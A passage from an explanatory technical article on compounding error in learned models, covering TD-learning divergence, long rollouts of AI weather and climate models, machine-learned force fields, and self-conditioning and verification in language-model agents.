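World models can also produce training data for agents that operate software. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model to predict what a phone's screen will show after a tap or a swipe. A language model first generates a task and a description of each screen along the way. The image model then edits the first screenshot to match the second description, edits the result to match the third, and so on.

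Another model scores every generated screen from 0 to 100 for how clearly it supports the next action, and a screen passes if it scores at least 90. A trajectory is usable only if every screen passes. The share of usable trajectories fell from 84.6 per cent at step 1 to 9.3 per cent at step 10.

Most of that fall would happen even without compounding error. If each screen had an independent 84.6 per cent chance of passing, 0.846¹⁰, or about 19 per cent, of ten-step trajectories would be usable. The table compares the measured share with this figure and with the share expected from the pass rates measured at each step.

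| Step | Screens that passed | Usable trajectories | Expected at a constant 84.6% | Expected from measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 39.8% | 43.3% | 39.8% |
| 8 | 79.4% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 9.3% | 18.8% | 12.9% |

The pass rate dropped by about five percentage points as the trajectories progressed, which lowers the expected share at step 10 from 19 to 13 per cent. The remaining gap is only about 11 trajectories. Of the 1,599 trajectories, 302 lasted ten steps, and the measured rates predict about 39 of those where the actual number was 28 (9.3 per cent). Longer tasks may simply be harder at every step.

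Ning and colleagues attribute the losses to compounding degradation. Their pass rates support only a modest role for it, but a second test shows it more clearly. When a model compared the generated screens with real ones, the average score fell from 70.7 after one step to 64.2 after five and 48.8 after ten. The results are compatible because the first check doesn't use a real screen, and a generated screen can have a clear button to press even if it differs from what the app would show.

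The data were useful despite these faults. A phone-operating agent trained on real recordings completed 42.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard test. Adding imagined trajectories to the training data raised this to 44.8 per cent, and also adding recoloured and restyled versions of real screens raised it to 48.3 per cent. On the 19 hardest tasks, however, the agent trained on all three kinds of data did slightly worse than the one trained on real data alone. Ning and colleagues suspect that errors in the longer imagined trajectories were the cause, though 19 tasks are too few to be sure.

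### Values trained on other values

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there onward. An agent with accurate values doesn't need long rollouts, because it can look one step ahead and choose the action that leads to the best combination of reward and value.

Nobody can supply the correct values as training examples, because they depend on everything that happens later. Agents instead use a relationship that correct values must satisfy:

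value of a state = reward + γ × value of the next state

*Temporal-difference learning* moves a value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. The feedback loop occurs during training, as each version of the model produces estimates that go into the targets for the next.

This is safe when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, start from the known result that replacing every estimate with its target is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But a realistic problem has far too many states for a table, so the agent has to use a model with fewer parameters than states. They give a counterexample in which the loop fails with such a model.

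A simple version has two states and one parameter, w. The model estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. Every move leads to state 2, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The model can represent them exactly with w = 0.

Suppose w = 1 and γ = 0.9. The estimates are 1 and 2. Since both states lead to state 2, both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The largest error has fallen from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction guarantees. But the model can't output 1.8 for both states, because its second estimate is always twice the first. The training program has to choose a new parameter w′ that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

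(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, or

w′ = (6γ/5)w

The new w is 1.08, so the estimates are 1.08 and 2.16, further from zero than before. Computing the targets multiplied the largest error by 0.9, but fitting the model to them multiplied it by 1.2. Each pass multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the loop diverges whenever γ is above 5/6. The table shows w, starting from 1.

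| Fits | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 47 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 2,200 | 30 million |

*TD Convergence* (2023) attributes the divergence to the fact that the state supplying the target has the larger multiplier on w. Raising w to bring the estimate for state 1 closer to its target raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. The divergence does not come from noise, a shortage of data or the lack of a correct solution.

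### What keeps value learning stable

The example gives both states equal weight in training, although an agent in this system would spend nearly all its time in state 2. If state 1 makes up a share p of the training examples, each fit multiplies w by

γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p)

With γ = 0.9, this is below one if p is less than a third. With γ = 0.99, p has to be below about 4 per cent. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that for linear models like this one, learning converges if the agent samples states as often as they occur under the policy it is evaluating.

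Most practical agents break that condition. They store old experience and reuse it many times, so their training data reflect earlier policies. Researchers call this *off-policy* learning. They use the term *deadly triad* for the combination of off-policy learning, targets based on estimates, and a model that shares parameters between states. Hanna explained in a 2025 lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which drew on 2018 work by Van Hasselt and colleagues, that designers can reduce any of the three without eliminating it.

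One remedy is to rely more on recorded rewards and less on estimated values. An *n-step return* adds up the next n recorded rewards, then adds an estimate weighted by γⁿ. In the two-state example, the multiplier becomes 6γⁿ/5. With γ = 0.9, two steps bring it below one, to 0.97. With γ = 0.99, it takes 19 steps. However, an older policy chose the recorded actions, so the rewards may differ from those the current policy would earn. Song and colleagues describe recent methods that avoid this bias by estimating the value of a whole chunk of actions, since the recorded rewards are the ones that chunk produced.

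Many agents also compute their targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the model that changes only slowly, so that the targets do not shift with every adjustment. This would not prevent divergence in the two-state example, where each fit already uses fixed targets from the previous w. If the copy moved only 1 per cent of the way to the new w each time, the estimates would take about 870 updates to double instead of nine. In a real task, the delay may give the agent time to collect new data that correct the estimates.

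Larger networks can help because they don't have to tie the values of different states together so closely. If the two-state model had a separate parameter for each state, it could match both targets exactly, and the contraction would still hold. Agents can also control how often they reuse each stored experience, which corresponds to lowering p.

Other work changes the learning rule or identifies cases where the ordinary rule converges. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers developed the algorithms GTD2 and TDC because the ordinary rule can diverge on off-policy data even with a linear model. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that the ordinary rule converges for some systems if the discount factor meets a certain condition. In these systems, the old and new policies must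 allow the same moves, and under each policy, moves from any state to another must be as common in the long run as moves back. The two-state example doesn't meet these requirements because the system never returns to state 1.

The kind of selection that misleads planners can also distort even stable value estimates. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value favours actions that it overrates, and the inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger reduced this overestimation by training two value networks and using the lower of their estimates in each target. The resulting estimates tend to be too low, which is usually less harmful because the agent does not favour actions that it underrates.

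## Weather models and molecular simulations run for many steps

A robot that plans with a learned model can keep its rollouts short because it measures its surroundings again after every action. A simulation of the climate or a liquid gets no new measurements and may run on its own output for thousands or millions of steps.

### Good for ten days, unphysical within months

Conventional weather models solve the equations of air flow. Learned models now beat them on standard accuracy scores for forecasts of up to 15 days. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. Many predict six hours ahead, so simulating a year takes 1,460 passes.

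A flaw that hardly affects a ten-day forecast can ruin a longer run. If a model amplifies an error by 2 per cent on every pass, the error roughly doubles over the forecast's 40 passes. At the same rate, it would grow by a factor of more than three trillion in a year.

Chaos limits forecasts of individual storms to about two weeks, even for an excellent model. Beyond that, a good rollout still produces plausible weather, whereas an unstable model eventually produces states that no real atmosphere could have.

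### Nine models, two years

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models, including Microsoft's Aurora and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They started each model from the weather of 1 January 2021 and ran it on its own output for two years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. They examined up to nine variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights.

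To detect *blow-up*, they recorded a variable's highest and lowest values worldwide and smoothed them over four days. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted a line to the logarithm of these values over every 30-day window. They defined the start of blow-up as the first window where the fit's R² exceeded 0.9.

They recorded a *loss of seasonality* when the strength of a model's patterns with wavelengths above 5,000 km stayed too far from ERA5's for at least 45 days in a row. The paper's appendix sets the limit for this difference at the full range of ERA5's values on the same calendar day between 1990 and 2019, but its main text sets it at twice that range.

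The table shows how many days passed before each failure. The ranges cover the different variables.

| Model | Days to blow-up | Days to loss of seasonality |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | None |
| SFNO | None | None |
| DLESyM (2 variables) | None | None |
| Pangu | None | 181–525, in 4 of 9 variables |
| GraphCast | 274–470 | 107–600, in 7 of 9 variables |
| AIFS | 16–416, in 3 of 9 variables | 377–599 |
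| GenCast | 71–217, in 6 of 9 variables | 79–105 |
| FuXi | 10–491, in 6 of 7 variables | 56–323 |
| FourCastNet (4 variables) | 8–9 | 60–64 |

Aurora and SFNO had one weakness, which was simulating humidity high in the atmosphere. When the researchers repeated the test from five starting times, the simulated humidity lost its seasonal cycle after an average of 311 days in Aurora and 391 in SFNO.

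A model can fail one test and pass the other. GraphCast's surface pressure blew up after 287 days but still passed the seasonality test, because blow-up starts in small areas and that test measures only planet-sized patterns. Pangu never blew up, but it settled into a state that no longer changed with the time of year. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because Pangu does not receive the date as an input.

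### Telling chaos from instability

The researchers also added random noise to every variable in the models' starting states, as large as that variable's normal variation, and compared the resulting rollouts with the undisturbed ones.

In GraphCast, the difference between the two rollouts soon grew exponentially. In Aurora and SFNO, it shrank at first as the models removed the noise, then rose again within ten days and levelled off. By then the two rollouts showed different but realistic weather.

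The fall and the rise involve different kinds of error. Random noise varies from one point to the next in a way that real air doesn't, so adding it moves the input away from the training data. A stable model shrinks this part of the error. The remaining error is a difference between two realistic states of the atmosphere, and it should grow because the real atmosphere is chaotic. A good weather model therefore has to damp errors in some directions and amplify them in others, so its overall amplification factor isn't enough to judge it by.

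Pangu and DLESyM also avoided blow-up but did less well. Pangu removed the noise but ended in unrealistic states, and DLESyM quickly amplified it. With noise ten times stronger, SFNO's two rollouts diverged rapidly, while the difference between Aurora's two rollouts still levelled off. When the researchers replaced Aurora's starting weather with a picture of a cat, the model produced realistic weather within about 50 passes.

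A model could pass such a test by replaying weather it had memorised. To check for this, Lehmann and colleagues started five Aurora rollouts from pure noise. Near the surface, the rollouts differed from one another about as much as the training data vary. Higher up, the variation was about a third as large. A copied state would be much closer to its nearest match in the training data than to the second nearest, but the states in Aurora's and SFNO's rollouts were not.

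The seasons, however, come from the date that Aurora receives on each pass. When the researchers gave it the weather of 1 January and the date of 1 June, its predictions switched to June weather within days. When they kept the date fixed, the seasons disappeared. So one part of the input, the date, is always correct, no matter how long the rollout.

### Which design choices matter

To find out why Aurora is so stable, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions with 113 million parameters, changing one feature at a time, and ran them for four simulated years. Most changes had no effect on stability. The models stayed stable with different layer designs, with 3 levels of the atmosphere instead of 13, and without the maps of land, soil and mountains. Without the date, the model remained stable but had no seasons. A version with only 21 million parameters also lost its realistic seasonal cycle.

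Models built for long climate runs usually have coarser grids than weather models, and some take longer steps, so either difference could explain their stability. The researchers trained versions with grid spacings of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees (about 25 and 165 km) and steps of 6 and 24 hours. All four combinations were stable for four years.

Step length did affect how long the models reproduced the seasons. For surface temperature, both 24-hour models passed the seasonality test for the full four years, while the 6-hour models failed it after 381 days on the fine grid and 244 on the coarse one. A 24-hour model needs only a quarter as many passes to cover the same period, which may be why it drifts less. The fine-grid models gradually built up too much small-scale detail, more so with the 24-hour step, though neither became unstable. The coarse 24-hour model had the most accurate seasonal cycle.

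One-step accuracy was only moderately related to seasonal accuracy. During training, the one-step error fell steadily, while the seasonal error generally fell but could jump from one check to the next. The results show that a fine grid and a short time step don't by themselves make a model unstable, at least in Aurora's type of network. The researchers did not retrain GraphCast or any other unstable model, so they can't say which change would make one stable.

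### Is poor fine detail the root cause?

A weather map can be described as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the long waves contain most of the energy. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) describes a simplified atmosphere in which the longest waves had about a million times the power of the shortest. Predicting such short waves correctly barely reduces the squared error that training minimises. The researchers also show that, for a simple network, the training signal fades exponentially as the waves get shorter. As a result, models tend to learn broad patterns and neglect fine detail, which is called *spectral bias*.

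Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that spectral bias is the universal cause of instability in learned models of turbulent flow. Waves of different lengths exchange energy, so errors in the short waves spread to the long ones. The rollout becomes unphysical but stays bounded if the long waves end up with too little energy, and blows up if they end up with too much. Standard forecast scores are poor predictors of these failures because the long waves dominate the scores. Map grids are distorted near the poles, which can also cause problems, so the researchers trained a network on a flow without poles. It still became unphysical after about 100 days.

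Their attempt to fix the problem helps test the theory. They first added a training penalty for errors in the short waves. Single predictions then had the right energy at every wavelength, but errors in the rollout grew faster than before. Adding a more accurate integrator kept the error steady for about 30 days, but the predictions were unphysical by day 60. They then also readjusted the network's last layers every two days during the rollout to restore the usual energy of the short waves. This version ran for 300,000 days with accurate long-term averages. A version for real weather, with three variables on a coarse grid, ran for ten years.

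Correcting the spectrum of single predictions was therefore not enough. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that turbulence amplifies even the smallest remaining errors in the short waves.

In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues found that the problem in GraphCast and AIFS begins with excess energy at short wavelengths and then spreads to longer ones, which supports part of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' theory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had been unsure about GraphCast because its spectral bias seemed to stay constant, and had suggested that its instability might have another cause.

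But stable models also have spectral bias. After two years, Aurora's surface winds had about 60 per cent of the real energy at wavelengths below 250 km, and SFNO's had about 50 per cent. Lehmann and colleagues attribute most of this blur to the individual predictions, since the long rollout added little. These models stayed stable despite the missing detail. They remove spurious detail, whereas GraphCast amplifies it. Ainslie and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure this difference between one-step error and amplification.

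A model can also avoid blow-up and still produce an unrealistic climate. In ten-year runs by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Pangu's average wind near the equator was far too strong, and a model based on SFNO had unrealistic averages near the poles. Individual maps from these runs could still look realistic, and the seasonality test doesn't check local averages. In ten-year runs by Lehmann and colleagues, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced plausible hot and cold spells, but none consistently matched how often real extremes occur.

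### Simulating decades and centuries

A *climate emulator* is a learned model built for long runs, in which only the statistics of the weather have to be right. An early example, *ACE* (2023), simulated 100 years without long-term drift, though its global rainfall fluctuated unrealistically from year to year.

Its successor, ACE2, has simulated up to 1,000 years, which takes almost 1.5 million passes. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict only two six-hour steps ahead, on a grid of about 110 km. After each pass, the total mass of dry air and the moisture budget are exactly right, so neither can drift as the particle number did in the nuclear calculations of Wu and colleagues. In 81-year runs, ACE2 reproduced the warming trend and most of the year-to-year changes in global temperature.

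ACE2 is given the correct sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide level at every step, rather than predicting the oceans itself. These inputs help keep the rollout stable, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the physical reason. They also limit what the model can be used for. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have mostly risen together, and when Watt-Meyer and colleagues changed them separately, ACE2's response was not entirely realistic. A stable run is therefore not enough reason to trust the model's predictions for a different climate.

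A model can be stable without information about the sea. In *LUCIE*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) built a small emulator whose only changing outside input is sunlight, and ran it 100 times for 100 simulated years each. Its grid is very coarse, at 3.75 degrees, and it tracks only five variables from one step to the next. It also has a penalty against spectral bias and predicts rates of change instead of the next state. The training program regularly ran the model in a feedback loop for two simulated years and kept the version with the most accurate average temperatures.

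NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with learned components. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that 35 of 37 starting points gave stable two-year runs, but only 22 gave stable 40-year runs. The starting dates were just ten days apart, so a single successful run is weak evidence of a model's reliability.

A later version completed 20 years from all 37 starting points, and 731 of 732 further runs lasted their full 22 years (*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, 2024). These runs were shorter than the earlier model's, but that does not explain the improvement, because about a quarter of the earlier model's runs would have failed by year 22 if its failures had come at a steady rate.

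### Simulating atoms

Molecular dynamics simulates the movement of atoms. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats. Density functional theory calculates these forces accurately but slowly. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026), it took about 20 seconds per step for a crystal of 149 atoms, so a million steps would take 231 days. A learned *force field*, which predicts the forces from the positions of the atoms, took between 0.006 and 0.065 seconds per step.

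Chemists use long molecular simulations to calculate averages, such as the typical distance between atoms or the speed at which molecules spread. As with weather, nobody expects a long simulation to follow the exact path of every atom. But the averages are meaningless if the simulation breaks bonds that should hold.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested whether force fields with accurate forces also give good simulations. They trained nine models and ran each on several materials. For water, they considered a simulation unstable once the distances between atoms moved far outside their usual distribution. The table shows five of the models, each trained on 10,000 arrangements of 64 water molecules. Each run lasted up to 500 picoseconds, or 500,000 steps. The true diffusion rate is 2.3 on the scale used here.

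| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time (picoseconds) | Error in diffusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | Run too short |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | Run too short |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the most accurate forces of the five models, but its simulations lasted only a twentieth of the planned time. SphereNet had by far the largest force error, and its simulations never became unstable, but their diffusion rate was almost completely wrong.

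The collapses were sudden. A few atoms moved into an arrangement unlike the training data, the model predicted an extreme force, and the simulation soon broke down. Shorter time steps did not help GemNet-T, which suggests that the problem was in the learned forces rather than in the way the program moved the atoms. Increasing the training data to 90,000 arrangements did not stabilise GemNet-T or DimeNet either.

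The way a model calculates forces can affect whether a simulation stays stable. The model can predict the energy and take its slope, which ensures that the forces conserve energy, or it can predict the forces directly, which is faster. Fu and colleagues tested both approaches on a small peptide, a short piece of protein. GemNet-T, which uses the slope, completed all six runs of 2.5 million steps, while the version that predicts forces directly completed none. Both were stable on a solid battery material.

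*MLIP Arena* (2025) found a similar difference in newer models. In simulations where energy should stay constant, models that predicted forces directly moved into increasingly unfamiliar states, and their energy errors grew. Models that calculated forces from the slope of the energy showed neither trend.

### Force fields in 2025 and 2026

Many newer force fields are pretrained on millions of calculations and are much more stable. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations*, Eastman, Pretti and Markland (2026) ran 15 of them on a drug-like molecule in water for 100,000 steps, at 400 kelvin to provoke any instability. No bonds broke and no model showed signs of instability, although the least accurate had seven times the energy error of the most accurate. All 15 calculate forces from the slope of the energy. Eastman and colleagues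 caution that problems could still appear in longer runs or other substances.

Minerals are a harder test because many contain combinations of elements that are rare in the training data. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) simulated about 1,500 minerals for 50 picoseconds each. Orb and MatterSim completed every run, as did UMA and MACE-OMAT, which have especially large training sets. CHGNet (2023) and M3GNet (2022) failed on more than 85 per cent. Energy and force errors early in a run poorly predicted which simulations would fail.

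Stable simulations were not always accurate. UMA's densities were off by 5.3 per cent on average and MACE-OMAT's by 6.9 per cent, while practical work usually allows at most 2 to 3 per cent. Orb, which predicts forces directly, was off by more than 80 per cent on how strongly the minerals resist deformation. That resistance depends on how forces change as atoms move, so a model can predict the forces well and still get the resistance wrong.

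Researchers who train a force field on their own small data set can still get unstable simulations. Usman and colleagues trained five designs on 1,000 arrangements of a cadmium selenide crystal and ran each for a million steps, or one nanosecond of simulated time. Allegro had the lowest force error but was unstable, and only NequIP was stable from the start.

The researchers then trained ten copies of each model, looked for arrangements on which the copies disagreed, calculated the correct forces for them and retrained the models with these examples. Like DAgger, this adds examples from situations that the model itself reached. MACE became stable after 34 examples were added, but Allegro was still unstable after 95 and PaiNN after 100. SchNet also remained unstable.

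The original training and test arrangements all came from the same 7.5-picosecond simulation, so the held-out test covered only the kinds of arrangement that appear in that time. The models had to run more than 130 times longer.

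## Language models that read their own output

A language model extends a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model reads the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. An answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore a rollout with a horizon of 1,000.

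Small numerical errors in a language model's output usually vanish between passes, unlike those in a weather model. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.93 when it should be 0.95, the program will probably still pick that token, and the next input is then exactly right. When the program picks a wrong token, the next input contains the whole mistake. Researchers who study this loop therefore mostly count mistakes instead of measuring how a small error grows, as is done for weather models.

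### Exposure bias

Developers first train a language model with teacher forcing, on text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue text it produced itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this mismatch became known as *exposure bias* and that Ranzato and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015. Their remedy used reinforcement learning, which scores text the model has generated, so that the model learns to correct its own mistakes instead of adding to them. Scheduled sampling, another remedy from 2015, mixes the model's own tokens into the training text.

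A language model trained only on human text may not learn to recover from its own errors, just as a driving model trained only on good driving may not learn to steer away from the kerb. Studies have reached different conclusions about how much harm this problem, called exposure bias, does. In 2020, Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich found that it was partly to blame when translation programs produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original, which happened mostly on texts unlike the training data. In 2021, Tianxing He and colleagues gave language models openings written by people and by the model itself, and compared the continuations. They found that the model's own openings did only limited harm, which did not seem to grow as the text went on, and suggested that the models could recover from a poor opening. In 2022, Kushal Arora and colleagues analysed text generation as a form of imitation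 learning and concluded that errors do accumulate, and that the usual test score on human text does not reflect this.

The last two groups used different measures, and all of these models were tiny by today's standards. Developers also now follow training on human text with large amounts of reinforcement learning on the model's own output, which changes the premise.

### The chance of a flawless answer

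Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more general objection. A slide from a 2023 debate carries the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where *autoregressive* means that each output becomes part of the next input. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out the reasoning. If every token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

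(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same formula applies to larger steps, such as lines of a proof or actions on a computer.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If e is the error rate per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without error, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun's argument proves that the chance of success tends to zero as tasks get longer for any fixed error rate, but it doesn't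 limit how reliably a model can complete a task of a given length if developers can keep lowering that rate.

Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that no mistake can be repaired.

### Clustered mistakes

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts a success rate of 37 per cent on tasks of 100 steps and 0.7 per cent on tasks of 500. The true success rates are 57 and 50 per cent, because the mistakes are concentrated in tasks that the model would fail anyway.

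Real agents, language models that work through a task by taking actions, show strong clustering of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, usually runs an agent six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. It succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures occurred at random, at the same rate per minute of human work, all six runs would have the same result on only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks.

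### A model with repairs

Dropping the third assumption changes the result most. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an agent that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. If e is the chance of going off track and r the chance of a repair, the agent leaves and returns equally often in the long run, so

e × (share of time on track) = r × (share of time off track)

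and the share of time on track is r/(e + r). With a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and a 20 per cent chance of repair, that is 0.2/0.21, or about 95 per cent.

| Steps | On track without repair | On track with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 69 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

When mistakes can be repaired, the length of the task hardly affects the chance of being on track. But if even a small share of mistakes is permanent, that chance again declines exponentially. If one mistake in ten can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance falls to 50% after about 680 steps. That is ten times as many steps as without repairs, because the other mistakes get fixed. For a long task, the rate of permanent mistakes therefore matters more than the overall error rate.

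Miranda suggests testing this by measuring success at many lengths and checking whether the exponential formula or the two-state model fits better, but the post reports no results.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate. They wanted a task so simple that a failure could only come from its length, so they chose one that needed no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total.

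The test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models were told to answer immediately, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With an accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, 86 per cent of runs would still have had no mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the first turn was already easy for the smaller ones.

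A running total has an amplification factor of exactly 1, so a total that is 7 too high stays 7 too high through every correct addition that follows. To avoid counting an old mistake again on each turn, Sinha and colleagues also scored whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score fell during the run, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

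The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each was tested separately, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Doctored histories

As a run gets longer, its context grows, which is known to make language models less accurate, and the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn.

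Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as more errors were planted in the history. The tendency of a language model to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors is called *self-conditioning*.

Larger models stopped losing accuracy over long histories without errors, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on the hundredth turn after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

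Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples in its instructions. A context full of errors need not be out of distribution, since people write plenty of error-filled text, and in such text another error is likely. A model that adds an error may therefore be predicting the text well even though it fails at the task.

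Self-conditioning makes errors compound, because each mistake in the context makes further mistakes more likely. Suppose the error rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with every mistake in the context. The expected number of mistakes is then 1.7 after 100 steps and about 19 after 300, compared with 1 and 3 at a constant 1 per cent error rate.

However, this effect can't explain why Qwen3-32B's flawless runs ended so soon, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters for tasks where a few mistakes would be acceptable or could be repaired, because it makes recovery harder.

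### What removes self-conditioning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train *thinking* models to write out their reasoning before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on the thinking versions of Qwen3, accuracy on the hundredth turn hardly changed however many errors they planted in the earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may make the model less likely to continue a text in the same style. The program also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, and the researchers saw no references to earlier answers in the reasoning they inspected. Ordinary Gemma3 models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the planted errors increased, but the researchers also had to invent the faulty reasoning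 for this test, which makes it harder to interpret.

Of three other fixes tested, showing the model only its most recent turns clearly helped, because older mistakes dropped out of the context. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but would fail on a task that depends on something from much earlier. Telling the model to check its previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it. A majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

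Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that a model could look up and add at once with at least 80 per cent accuracy. None of the models they tried got past six without written reasoning. When the leading models of mid-2025 used it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one mistake in 9,800 additions. Several generations of stronger models have come out since.

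Sinha and colleagues read another group's annotated records of failed agents to see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work. They judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20 per cent of cases on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on a simulated shopping site and 48 per cent on a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, because an agent can also repeat itself when it can't find a better approach, and they acknowledge that the correctness of a step in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

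### Tests, proof checkers and retries

A model that checks its own work can make the same kind of mistake twice, so an outside check is more useful. A programming agent can run tests, and a model that writes mathematics in a formal language such as Lean can use a program to verify each step.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the basic arithmetic. An error gets through only if it occurs and the check misses it. If d is the share of errors that the check detects, the error rate falls from e to about

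e(1 − d)

provided that the model can retry whatever the check rejects. With a 1 per cent error rate and a check that catches 90 per cent of errors, the chance of success falls to one half after nearly 700 steps instead of 69.

The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. About 0.6 per cent of complete attempts will be correct. If the checker tests only finished proofs, the model needs about 169 attempts on average, or 16,900 steps. If the checker tests every step and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs about 105 steps in total. The expected number of steps then grows linearly with the length of the proof instead of exponentially, because a mistake never becomes part of the next input.

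Both calculations assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which was far from true in the GPT-5 results. On the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a perfect checker and several attempts would have raised the success rate only from about half to about two-thirds, because every run failed on the remaining third.

Checks also vary in what they guarantee. Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so a wrong program can pass them. A proof checker is far stricter, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the user meant to prove. If a check systematically misses one kind of error, retrying until an output passes selects for that kind of error, much as a planner selects plans that its world model overrates.

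### Time horizons

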